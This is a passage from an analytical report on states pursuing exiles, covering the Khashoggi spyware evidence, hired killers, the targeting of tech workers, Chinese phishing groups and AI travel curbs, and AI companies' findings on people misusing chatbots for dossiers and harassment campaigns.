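Priest said the assumption was that the Emirates used the phone to spy on Khashoggi, but that she could not prove it. Even if they did, they would have had to pass the information to Riyadh for it to play any part in the murder.

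Pegasus infected Cengiz's phone four days after Khashoggi died, so the infection can't have helped his killers. Nobody has said publicly whether Khashoggi's own phones were infected. He left them with Cengiz when he entered the consulate, and she gave them to the Turkish authorities.

People who blame spyware for the murder often go further than this evidence. Abdulaziz believes that the infection of his phone led to Khashoggi's death, and Citizen Lab (2019) called the use of commercial spyware in the murder "integral". Yet the killers didn't need spyware to learn where Khashoggi would be, because he told the consulate himself. In one of the recorded calls the attaché said "we were all shocked", presumably about Khashoggi's unannounced visit, which suggests that the consulate hadn't been following his plans. However, Turkish intelligence reported that a Saudi team had swept the consulate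 for listening devices on 27 September, the day before he first appeared. This could mean the Saudis expected him, though the sweep may have been routine.

Spyware could have mattered earlier, by persuading officials in Riyadh that Khashoggi was more dangerous than his columns suggested. That is plausible, but it hasn't been proven that Saudi officials read his private messages or that what they read changed their minds. The declassified American assessment doesn't mention spyware.

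NSO said its technology "was not associated in any way with the heinous murder", including by listening, monitoring or tracking. Its lawyer called the finding about Elatr's phone false and technically impossible. NSO may be right that its product didn't cause the murder, but its claim that nobody used Pegasus against Khashoggi's family conflicts with the forensic evidence from two phones.

### Why states hire criminals

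Saudi Arabia used its own officials, and investigators soon learned their names, flights and hotels. A state that hires criminals leaves fewer traces. The best-documented example of such hiring is Iran's attempts to silence Masih Alinejad, an Iranian-American journalist in New York.

According to the Justice Department, Iranian intelligence officials first plotted to kidnap her in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, hired two organised crime leaders, Rafat Amirov and Polad Omarov, to kill her for $500,000. A New York jury convicted both men in March 2025, and a judge later sentenced them to 25 years in prison (Justice Department, *Two Russian Mob Leaders Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison For Murder-For-Hire*).

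The Guards then turned to Farhad Shakeri, who offered $100,000 to Carlisle Rivera, a convicted murderer in New York, and Rivera recruited a friend. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the pair bought a gun and disposable phones, followed Alinejad to a talk at a university in Connecticut, and repeatedly watched a Brooklyn house where the Guards believed she lived. They spent months on this without killing her. Rivera was sentenced to 15 years in prison and his friend to ten. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that Shakeri is still at large and that prosecutors have charged more than a dozen other people over plots against Alinejad since July 2021.

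The $100,000 offered to kill Alinejad was not much more than the $75,000 that I-Soon allegedly charged for the most expensive inboxes it hacked. Neither figure includes the state's planning costs, but money is clearly not the main obstacle to killing an exile. Local criminals also need no visa and attract less attention than a team of foreign officers. Each middleman gives the state more deniability, because the gunman may not know who is paying.

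A state that hires criminals gives up control. Criminals work for money and may have no experience finding someone in hiding. They may also turn out to be informants. US prosecutors say that a man working with a former Indian intelligence officer tried to hire a killer for Gurpatwant Singh Pannun, a Sikh separatist in New York, and that the supposed killer was an undercover agent. A British court convicted two Romanian men of stabbing Pouria Zeraati, an Iranian television presenter, and prosecutors established that the men were working for Iran.

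We know the Alinejad plots in detail because the police stopped them and prosecutors had to prove them in court. A well-executed contract killing may look like an ordinary unsolved murder, so these foiled plots don't show that hired killers usually fail. Several have succeeded. In February 2024 men in fake police uniforms abducted Ronald Ojeda, a former Venezuelan army lieutenant, from his flat in Santiago. Nine days later police found his dismembered body in a suitcase under concrete. Chilean prosecutors concluded that Venezuela's government had ordered the killing and a Venezuelan gang had carried it out.

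In January 2025 a Thai gunman killed Lim Kimya, a former Cambodian opposition legislator, in Thailand and fled to Cambodia. Cambodia sent him back, and a Thai court jailed him for life. Two Cambodian suspects, one of whom has ties to the former prime minister Hun Sen, remain free. Cambodia could return the gunman with little risk to whoever hired him.

It is less clear who was responsible for killing Roberto Samcam, a former Nicaraguan army major and prominent critic of President Daniel Ortega. Attackers shot him dead at his home near San José, Costa Rica, in June 2025. He was at least the third Nicaraguan exile killed in Costa Rica in recent years. CIVICUS Lens treats the murder as the work of the Nicaraguan government but cites no court finding or other direct proof.

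### Do a few killings deter many exiles?

CIVICUS Lens argues that Samcam's death sent a message to the hundreds of thousands of Nicaraguans in Costa Rica that exile offers no safety. This is plausible, because exiles can't calculate the odds of being next, and one murder in the same city may frighten them more than many threatening emails. Hired killers suit this purpose because other exiles will guess who ordered the murder even if no court can prove it.

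There is little evidence of a wide effect, however. Nobody seems to have measured whether exiles from a country publish or protest less after one of them dies. Measuring this would be hard because the same governments are usually also threatening relatives and hacking phones, and any of these could cause a drop in activity.

The effect on people close to a target is much easier to see. By 2021 both Elatr and Cengiz were living in hiding, and friends had dropped them out of fear for their own safety. Elatr, a former airline supervisor, was earning $2.70 an hour in a restaurant. Cengiz, a scholar of the Persian Gulf, could no longer travel to any Arab country. Associated Press' *Man sentenced to 15 years for assassination plot against Iranian American journalist* reports that Alinejad and her husband told a court they had moved house often and seen less of their children. She has kept speaking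 out, but she is famous and has had the FBI's help, so her persistence is weak evidence of what an unknown exile would do.

Killings can also backfire. Many people first heard of transnational repression through Khashoggi's murder, which made his criticism of the crown prince far better known than his columns had.

### What the perpetrators have paid

The people who carry out these attacks sometimes go to prison for decades, but those who give the orders have faced much lighter consequences. Saudi Arabia tried some of Khashoggi's killers in secret. In 2020 its prosecutors announced final sentences against eight people and declared the matter closed, according to The Siasat Daily's *French judge opens inquiry into Khashoggi killing against Saudi Crown Prince*. Several governments sanctioned individual Saudi officials, but Callamard expressed concern in her 2019 report that so few states had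 reacted to the killing, according to a summary by UN News (2019). Axios' *U.S. releases report finding Saudi prince approved Khashoggi operation* (2021) reports that the first Trump administration withheld the U.S. assessment of the killing from the public for more than a year.

The crown prince was isolated for a time, which was probably the most serious consequence for a government that wants foreign investment. Gorokhovskaia told AFP that the reaction was instant, but that governments did not keep up the pressure and relations more or less returned to normal. In late 2025 the crown prince visited the White House, where he called Khashoggi's murder a huge mistake without admitting any part in it, according to Euronews' *Un giudice istruttore francese indagherà sulla morte di Jamal Khashoggi nel 2018* (2026).

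These consequences may still have prevented some attacks, since nobody outside a government can count the operations its officials considered and dropped. But exposure alone did not stop Iran, which kept trying to kill Alinejad after American prosecutors had revealed the kidnapping plot.

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled that two rights groups could bring a complaint accusing the Saudi crown prince of complicity in torture and enforced disappearance. French anti-terrorism prosecutors had argued that the groups had no standing. An investigating judge will now examine the complaint. Associated Press' *A French judge will look into complaints against Saudi crown prince* (2026) reports that nobody has charged him.

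## Have technologists themselves been targeted?

Most of the people described so far were activists, journalists or politicians. States have also targeted software engineers, company founders and chip makers, though not always for their technical knowledge. Iran wanted an engineer's contacts, Saudi Arabia wanted Twitter's user data, and Belarus wanted to punish a founder for their politics. China, by contrast, has tried to steal from chip companies and to keep its own AI specialists from leaving.

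### Engineers and employees as a way to reach others

Behdad Esfahbod, an Iranian-Canadian software engineer who worked for Facebook and previously for Google, visited his family in Iran in 2020. RFE/RL reported that agents of the Revolutionary Guards arrested him and held him in solitary confinement in Evin prison for a week. They took his devices and copied the private information and contacts in his social media accounts and messaging apps. The arrest exposed the people who had written to him, much as spyware would have done.

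The interrogators asked Esfahbod mainly about his contacts with groups that help Iranians get round internet censorship. ASL19's *Statement on Behdad Esfahbod's Interrogation by Iranian Authorities* (2020) explains that ASL19, one of these groups, was their main interest even though he had never worked for it. The Washington Times (2020) reports that they coerced him into agreeing to spy on activists at ASL19 and two other groups, United for Iran in California and Small Media in Britain. They also wanted him to inform on Mehdi Yahyanejad, whom he had known for about ten years and who had co-founded NetFreedom Pioneers, a group that uses satellite television to get internet content to Iranians.

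At first, the Guards seem to have valued Esfahbod for the people he knew, not for his employer or his code. They showed no immediate interest in his colleagues at Facebook, though they might have come to that later. Esfahbod apparently traced their interest to photos he had posted of himself with activists at RightsCon, a human rights conference, in 2016. If he was right, being photographed with activists can be enough to draw a state's attention to an engineer four years later.

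The Guards let Esfahbod go on the understanding that he would spy for them, but he went public on 17 August 2020. According to IranWire, a summons reached his sister's house the same day, giving him five days to report to a court at Evin. He had already left Iran and could ignore it, but his sister knew that officials had her address. He wrote that he had been too anxious to work since his return. In *Behdad Esfahbod Iran Detention*, on his website, he credits his Canadian citizenship with his freedom and safety.

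Most of the story comes from Esfahbod himself. ASL19 learned of the questions from him, so its statement doesn't independently confirm them, though the organization says Iranian authorities often intimidate people this way. His account is believable partly because he admits something unflattering, that he saw no point in resisting and agreed to inform on people he knew.

Saudi Arabia used money instead of threats. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* describes a bribery scheme to get information about Twitter users for the kingdom and its royal family through Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. The information could be used to identify and locate users, according to the department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Abouammo of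 acting as a foreign agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

An employee like this can help a state identify the people behind anonymous accounts, which many critics of the Saudi government use. Spyware can't do this, because an operator has to know whose phone to infect. Abouammo was not an engineer. A company that worries only about its technical staff may overlook people in sales, support or partnerships who can see the same accounts.

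Xinjiang Jin, a software engineer in China, worked for the American video-meeting company Zoom as its main liaison with Chinese police and intelligence. Reuters' *Zoom exec charged with disrupting Tiananmen meetings* reports that US prosecutors charged him in December 2020 with helping to shut down online meetings commemorating the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The court papers didn't name Zoom, but the company confirmed that it was his employer, according to Axios' *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* (2020).

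Jin faced two charges, conspiring to harass people and conspiring to transfer a "means of identification", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*. The second charge suggests that prosecutors believed the scheme involved users' identities as well as their meetings. In an amended complaint, the department charged ten people in all, including six officers of China's police ministry and two officials of its internet regulator. These are accusations, not court findings.

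Whether Jin helped willingly or felt he had no choice makes little difference to the people in the meetings. His job was to deal with the police of the country where he lived, and they could arrest him if he refused a request. Axios notes that researchers and American officials had already warned that Beijing might force employees in China to hand over private company data. An exile who uses an American app instead of a Chinese one can still be exposed if the American company gives staff in China access to its systems.

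### PandaDoc and the arrest of a founder's employees

Belarus instead used employees as hostages. PandaDoc is a software company that had an office in Minsk. After the disputed presidential election of August 2020, its chief executive, Mikita Mikado, publicly condemned the repression of protesters. He and his co-founder also launched Protect Belarus, an initiative to support police and other security officers who had lost their jobs for refusing to carry out criminal orders, according to *Dzmitry Rabtsevich*, a case record from the Belarusian human rights group Viasna. The government depended on the police to stay in power, so it had good reason to fear an initiative that made it easier for them to quit.

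On 2 September financial investigators raided the Minsk office. Mikado told Reuters that the investigators were holding employees hostage and that he believed his interviews about the political situation had prompted the raid. Belsat's *PandaDoc manager released* reports that they questioned more than 100 employees over two days. They arrested four, including the director, the chief accountant and the product director.

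The authorities first accused the four of embezzlement and then, on 11 September, charged them with fraud. The company called the accusations false. Belsat reports that Belarusian human rights groups had recognised all four as political prisoners by 7 September, before anyone outside the investigation could have examined the accounts. The timing of the raid is stronger evidence of a political motive, since it came only weeks after the founders began offering money to officers who quit.

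The director, Dzmitry Rabtsevich, was free by mid-October, but the product director, Viktar Kuushynau, stayed in custody for almost a year, until August 2021. The Tribune reports that Mikado shut down his initiative to try to free his employees. If so, the arrests achieved what the government presumably wanted from him. But Belarus also lost a software employer. PandaDoc opened offices in Ukraine and Poland in 2021 and dissolved its Belarusian company in February 2022, according to Charter 97's *PandaDoc Finally Liquidated The Legal Entity In Belarus* (2022).

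This was coercion by proxy, with colleagues in place of relatives. Colleagues are in some ways easier to use, because the state can accuse a company's accountant of fraud more plausibly than an exile's mother and present the arrests as an ordinary financial case. A founder can do more to prevent this than an exile with elderly parents can, because he can move his office before he speaks out, though Mikado moved his only afterwards.

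### The same hackers pursued exiles and chip companies

GLITTER CARP, the group that sent fake login pages to Uyghurs, Tibetans and Hong Kongers, also seems to have targeted the chip industry. *Phish and Chips*, a study by the American security company Proofpoint, describes a Chinese-aligned group it calls UNK_SparkyCarp, which sent phishing emails to a Taiwanese semiconductor company in November 2024 and March 2025. The March emails imitated login security warnings, as did some of GLITTER CARP's emails to activists.

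Brown and colleagues concluded from the shared servers and similar phishing tools that the two groups' activity matched. One domain that hosted tracking pixels in the emails to the chip company is also on their list of suspected GLITTER CARP domains. However, they found no victims in common and describe the campaigns as related but not necessarily identical.

Another link between the targeting of exiles and of the chip industry involves a different group, which Proofpoint calls UNK_DropPitch. In April 2025 it emailed analysts at large investment banks who specialised in Taiwan's chip industry, posing as a financial firm that wanted to work with them. The emails linked to a file that installed a simple backdoor called HealthKick when opened. The sender's address used the name Amelia W. Chavez. Brown and colleagues found that someone using the name Amelia Chavez and a slightly different address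 had posed as a human rights researcher and tried to deliver HealthKick to the World Uyghur Congress and a Tibetan activist.

The Congress and the Tibetan activist also received GLITTER CARP's phishing emails, so two groups with different tools were each connected to attacks on both exiles and people in or around the chip industry. Brown and colleagues think the groups most likely coordinated in some way, but they couldn't tell whether the coordination was formal or informal, or whether one office was giving orders to both.

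They take the mix of targets as a sign that GLITTER CARP is a private contractor. A government unit that watches Uyghurs would have little reason to steal passwords from a chip company, but a firm with several customers would do both jobs. Other evidence makes this plausible. I-Soon sold to several branches of the Chinese state, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged hackers linked to another private Chinese firm, Chengdu 404, over intrusions against more than 100 victims around the world. Chinese policy also encourages such firms. In 2017 Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy, under which private companies must cooperate with the state and can compete for its contracts.

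But the same overlap could have other causes. Two groups with different employers might leave similar traces because they rent servers and phishing kits from one supplier. A large intelligence ministry might also assign the same office to pursue both dissidents and foreign technology. Brown and colleagues' medium confidence in the contractor theory therefore seems about right.

If they are correct, a state that wanted a laboratory's passwords wouldn't need to build a new hacking unit, because it could hire a company that already had the servers and fake login pages. An exiled engineer's inbox might also interest two customers: a police bureau that wants to know which dissidents she talks to, and a ministry that wants her employer's designs. If prosecutors are right that some Chinese hackers break in first and look for a buyer afterwards, she would be an especially attractive target.

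The chip campaigns also show which employees such groups approach first. One group wrote to recruitment and personnel staff from hacked Taiwanese university accounts, posing as a graduate student looking for a job. Another started harmless-looking conversations with a chip company's legal staff. Recruiters have to open CVs from strangers, so telling them to ignore unexpected attachments wouldn't work.

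Proofpoint had seen only occasional Chinese attacks on the chip industry before March 2025. Over the next few months, several groups began targeting it. Proofpoint links the increase to China's wish to make its own advanced chips, which American and Taiwanese export controls have made more urgent. Proofpoint sees only the attacks in its own data, so the true increase may have been smaller or larger.

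These attacks on chip companies were espionage, not transnational repression. The attackers probably wanted designs, business plans or market information, and nothing suggests they were trying to silence anybody.

### China's travel limits on AI staff

China has also become more reluctant to let people with valuable technical knowledge leave. Exit control differs from pursuit abroad because the state is holding people who are still in the country. But it shows how much a government values certain skills, and it affects who can go into exile.

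Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not forbid it. By May 2026 they had begun requiring some people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials chose people by their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer, so even a junior researcher could presumably need approval.

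The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes a stricter system, in which companies ask senior researchers to hand over their passports. It attributes this to Bloomberg's report, but the version of that report in The Straits Times mentions only state-owned companies holding passports, so the approval requirement is better supported than the passport claim.

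Most recently, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported on 28 September 2026 that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need Beijing's approval, even for short trips. Officials had already notified several people, but it was unclear whether the rule would cover the families of everyone on the list.

All of this comes from unnamed people, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg. A separate regulation that took effect on 15 September is public. ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) reports that it lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving for breaking technology import or export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The authorities don't have to disclose the ban to the person if that might affect national security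 or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might learn of it only at the airport.

Chinese officials say the regulation doesn't restrict ordinary travel. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), they present it as a response to the growing number of Chinese people who go abroad and the dangers they face there. Part of it does aim to stop criminals from luring people overseas and forcing them to work in phone scams. Most Chinese tourists and students will probably never notice the new rules. But Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that China defines national security so broadly that people could easily find themselves under a ban. An AI researcher has more reason to worry than a tourist, because it is hard to say which of the things she knows might count as protected technology.

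Two of these measures also give the state more power over people who are already abroad. Under the new regulation, citizens who commit an offence overseas that endangers national security can be barred from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. Someone who has lived abroad for years could go home to see a sick parent and be unable to leave, somewhat as Esfahbod was, though the regulation provides for a travel ban rather than detention.

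The family rule could work in a similar way. If an executive is allowed to travel but his wife and children are not, he has a strong reason to come back. Bloomberg's sources say the rule is meant to keep know-how in China, and nobody has shown that officials intend to use families to make executives return. Whatever the intent, an executive who stayed abroad would leave behind relatives whom officials could threaten.

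The limits may also affect when in their careers people leave. Bloomberg suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose early between staying in China and going abroad. Those who go early would be harder to control, because they wouldn't yet be on any list, but would know less about China's most advanced systems. An offshore reserve might be unable to recruit most of the experienced people in an entrenched regime's best laboratories, because they could no longer leave.

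### Has an origin state pursued an AI researcher abroad?

The case of Manus comes close. Manus is an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of its founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they couldn't leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

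Xiao and Ji both lived in Singapore, so the state had regained control of two AI founders who had already moved abroad. But it did so with a summons rather than threats or agents on foreign soil, and the ban applied inside China. There is no sign that either man had criticised the government, so the case looks more like a business dispute in which the state held the founders until it got what it wanted. A government could do the same to researchers whose work it wanted back. The case also suggests that moving a company's headquarters abroad gives its founders limited protection if they still go to Beijing when summoned.

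A quieter attempt to recover or recruit an AI researcher might never become public. We know what happened to Esfahbod because he described it, months after his arrest. If he had kept his promise to the Guards, ASL19 would probably never have heard about the questions, and his trip would have looked like an ordinary family visit. A researcher who goes home because officials have threatened her parents may tell colleagues only that she wants to be near her family. Her employer would have little reason to doubt her, and the case would not appear in Freedom House's count.

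Timing may also help explain why few such cases are public. Bloomberg notes that much of China's best AI talent emerged only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly at companies inside the country. Few of these people have had time to leave, become well known abroad and fall out with the government. A state that can stop them from leaving also has less need to pursue them abroad. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers abroad are safe, particularly those who left before the travel limits began and still have family in China.

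## What does AI change in the pursuit of exiles?

Every method described so far works without modern AI, and most predate it. But they take staff time, because someone has to find the exile, compile a file, translate posts, write plausible messages, run fake accounts and break into inboxes. AI can do part of each job. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at the American AI company Anthropic, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target.

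Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can see what people ask it to do. Their reports describe in detail what users typed but give much weaker evidence of what happened afterwards. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) surveyed the whole field in *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, written for ECNL, a European group that works on civil society law. They openly mix real cases with hypothetical ones, and they warn that outsiders often can't tell whether a surveillance tool uses AI. They note that the spyware Pegasus doesn't currently depend on it.

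### Finding people

Harrison and Wisniak warn that a government could use face recognition software to match a single photo from a demonstration abroad to its own records and identify someone who had counted on being anonymous. This is plausible, since most states hold passport photos of their citizens, and it would make footage like that from the Uyghur assembly in Sarajevo more useful to a government. But Harrison and Wisniak don't cite any exile whom a state identified this way.

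The examples Harrison and Wisniak document are of domestic camera systems. Moscow's cameras can follow people in real time, and Rwandan police have helped run a face recognition network in Kigali since 2019. In May 2025 Turkey awarded a contract worth 5.7 million lira for face recognition and related equipment at Istanbul's police headquarters. The Turkish case matters most to exiles because Harrison and Wisniak describe Turkey as increasingly cooperative with China's pursuit of Uyghurs, though they don't show that Turkish police have given China any images.

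Monitoring of online posts is better documented. Egypt's government used an AI system to scan Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, WhatsApp and other services for 26 topics, including insults to religion and calls for illegal demonstrations. Harrison and Wisniak write that this scanning may also cover activists abroad, and that Egypt has used AI-driven surveillance against dissidents living outside the country. Their main example is a 2019 report of a hacking campaign that used apps on targets' phones to copy files, track locations and identify contacts. They say only that the campaign may have reached beyond Egypt, and they don't explain what part AI played in it.

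A group of ChatGPT users whose vocabulary suggested links to China's police asked the model to outline a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send alerts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it. Chinese government entities had earlier asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for an "early warning" system to track the travel of people they classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. These requests are evidence that officials want such systems, but they don't show whether any have been built.

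AI can't analyse data that a state doesn't have. In spring 2026 a security researcher uncovered a tracking platform made for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. According to the rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), the platform's file on Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent of The Telegraph, recorded her 78 times at one intersection and included a graph of her associates. Chinese police can collect such records at home, where they control the cameras or can demand access to them. To follow Yan through London in the same way, they would need the host state's help, a hacked camera network, a hacked phone or her own posts.

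### Compiling a file

The best-documented use of AI against exile communities is writing dossiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. HRIC (2026) recounts one that Anthropic suspects was aligned with the Chinese government, in which operators had Claude write files on individuals, lists of leads for investigators and daily situation reports. The targets included the Tibetan government-in-exile, the International Campaign for Tibet, Students for a Free Tibet, Falun Gong practitioners and their media, Catholic cardinals across Asia and the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. Other users in China with links to the police and state security targeted people who organise commemorations of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

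The operators collected birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts, as well as floor plans, structural diagrams and photographs of religious buildings. Monitoring opinions doesn't require floor plans, so the operators may have wanted to prepare for physical action, such as watching or entering the buildings, though nothing public indicates that anyone did.

In another Chinese case, according to TNW, Claude scored social media posts by political sensitivity and flagged people for what the operators called control. TNW also describes an office that now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), an article on the digital rights site anoni.net, reports that the users in Anthropic's surveillance cases included state bodies, state contractors and commercial spyware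 vendors. Anthropic classed some of these cases as transnational repression.

A trained analyst could have written any of these files from public sources. AI saves the analyst time, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. Many of the thousands of investigations a month may contain errors, because language models sometimes invent details or merge two people who share a name, and an office working at that speed can't check every file carefully. These errors don't help exiles much, since an officer who trusts a mistaken file might question the wrong family.

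Klein's observation that AI hasn't changed whom governments target fits the list of Tibetan organisations and church leaders, all of whom interested Beijing long before AI. That may change as files take less time to compile. If an analyst could finish one in ten minutes instead of a week, an office that had kept files only on prominent critics could keep one on everybody who has signed a petition, or every engineer who has emigrated. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the country's internet censorship system, is developing AI tools that estimate people's "political risk" before they have done anything in public, according to documents that Vanderbilt University uncovered and HRIC summarised. Those tools draw on internet traffic, location data and phone records, which a government can get far more easily for people at home than for exiles.

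Harrison and Wisniak go much further. They expect that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could watch whole diaspora communities around the clock, unmask anonymous activists and rank people for harassment or detention. A government could then deny responsibility by claiming that the agent had acted on its own. Anthropic's scoring case is the nearest documented example, but people directed that work. In a later article, *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, Harrison and Wisniak (2026) describe such tools as ones that "have been, or could be" used, and concede that knowledge of the subject is incomplete. Most of the evidence on the use of agents against exiles concerns what could be done rather than what has been done.

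### Translating and making contact

Translation may matter more than AI's more dramatic uses to smaller governments and local police offices, which have few staff who can write fluent English or Japanese. OpenAI has caught Chinese operators asking for text in English, Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Criminals also seem to value translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as American lawyers and used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims.

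Better translation removes a warning sign for exiles. Mehmet Tohti, the Uyghur-Canadian activist, distrusted a fake Google alert partly because it was in Chinese characters, which he doesn't read. An attacker with a decent AI model could easily avoid that mistake. Models are weaker in Uyghur and Tibetan because they have much less text in those languages to learn from. This gives exiles some protection, but it is shrinking. In 2026 China launched DeepZang, an AI platform that works in Tibetan and repeats the official line on Tibet, according to HRIC. There is no public evidence that officials have used it to read what Tibetan exiles write or to deceive them.

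AI already seems to help some attackers with first contact. GLITTER CARP, the Chinese group that sends fake login pages to activists, made errors that suggested automation, and the person who impersonated a Taiwanese editor once sent a link copied from ChatGPT. Separately, accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to draft English emails to American state officials and policy analysts. The senders claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used on the mainland. OpenAI reports that they also asked for guidance on face-swapping software. If they learned to swap faces live, a video call would become a less reliable way to check a sender's identity.

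A romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia suggests how much of an online approach can be automated. Advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to Telegram. There, people using ChatGPT won their trust and passed them to a "mentor", who pressed them for money. OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. A state could approach exiles the same way, using software to send the opening messages and having an officer take over when someone replies, but no published case shows a state doing this.

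Some precautions can work even against fluent messages because they don't depend on spotting bad grammar. Kuochun Hung became suspicious because a supposed senior editor asked basic questions, and Scilla Alecci protected herself by refusing to open a link and asking for the documents another way.

### "Cyber special operations"

For the harassment stage, there is an account from inside a police organisation. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had banned a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had mainly used the model to edit regular status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad.

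According to the user, 300 operators in one province worked on these campaigns, and other provinces had equivalent teams. They used thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms. The reports listed over 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics, including posting insults, stoking quarrels among dissidents, hacking livestreams and targeting families. The user also mentioned AI models for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, most of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. According to one monthly report, teams had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images.

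Some of the tactics need no AI. According to the user, operators once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Someone without a secure right to stay might find that more frightening than online insults. A Chinese security official also described forging US county court documents to get a social media platform to remove content. The attempt stopped before it was complete, but the official thought it had potential.

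All of this comes from one person's paperwork, and officials who write progress reports have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI therefore looked for public traces of the campaigns and found several:

- The user described a website that exposed personal details of over 20 dissidents and called itself a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". A site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence network in 2024 used exactly that phrase in its logo.
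- The user said that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the activist Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported just such a rumour in 2023.
- Operators supposedly provoked Hui Bo, a dissident on X, into arguments, reported his replies thousands of times and created dozens of accounts that resembled his. In November 2025 X was restricting his account, and searches for his name returned the copies first.
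- Five Bluesky accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui all dated from 5 December 2024, which fits a claim that operators wanted to occupy dissidents' names before they moved there.

These matches make it hard to dismiss the reports as fantasy, but they don't prove the parts that left no public trace. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether anyone had filed the false complaints against Hui, whether the provincial teams had used the AI models the user named, or whether operators had impersonated immigration officials. It also had no way to count the staff.

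The obituary campaign took place in August 2023, before either of the two named language models existed, and the exposure website was online by May 2024. The best-confirmed harassment in the reports therefore came from people using fake accounts. If one province really employs 300 people on such work, AI hasn't replaced them. The clearest use of AI for deception in the reports was to make "screenshots" that operators sometimes attached to false complaints as evidence.

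The results were poor by the user's own account. One unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 percent, received over 300 shares or comments. Someone merely boasting to superiors would probably have left that figure out, so the other numbers are a little more credible. The reports also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, become less active or given up. OpenAI couldn't verify this but thought readers should take it seriously.

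Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator for these reports, called the effort "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. The word describes the staffing and range of tactics well, but not how many people the posts reached.

### When the model refuses

In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The proposed plan included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report that described a very similar campaign.

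OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, next to images mocking Takaichi. Few people saw them. The most popular image on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the YouTube channel OpenAI found had more than four. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

The refusal didn't prevent the campaign and probably didn't cause its failure, since such campaigns usually lack readers, not text. Axios reports that the operators probably ran Chinese models on their own machines instead. The creator of one Pixiv account labelled four of five anti-Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated, but they don't appear to have come from OpenAI's models.

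OpenAI's June 2026 report describes similar work by what was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The team asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", and for short insults to post at him. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li. The team also targeted other Chinese commentators abroad, and asked for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms. Most of the posts OpenAI found from this team and a second group received little or no response. OpenAI doesn't know why these operators used an American model when Chinese ones were available.

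Another campaign in 2026 attacked Penpa Tsering, the re-elected leader of the Tibetan exile government, with AI-made images and also used them to cast doubt on the exiles' parliamentary elections. It involved 90 Facebook accounts and 13 Instagram profiles and attracted almost no genuine engagement, according to HRIC.

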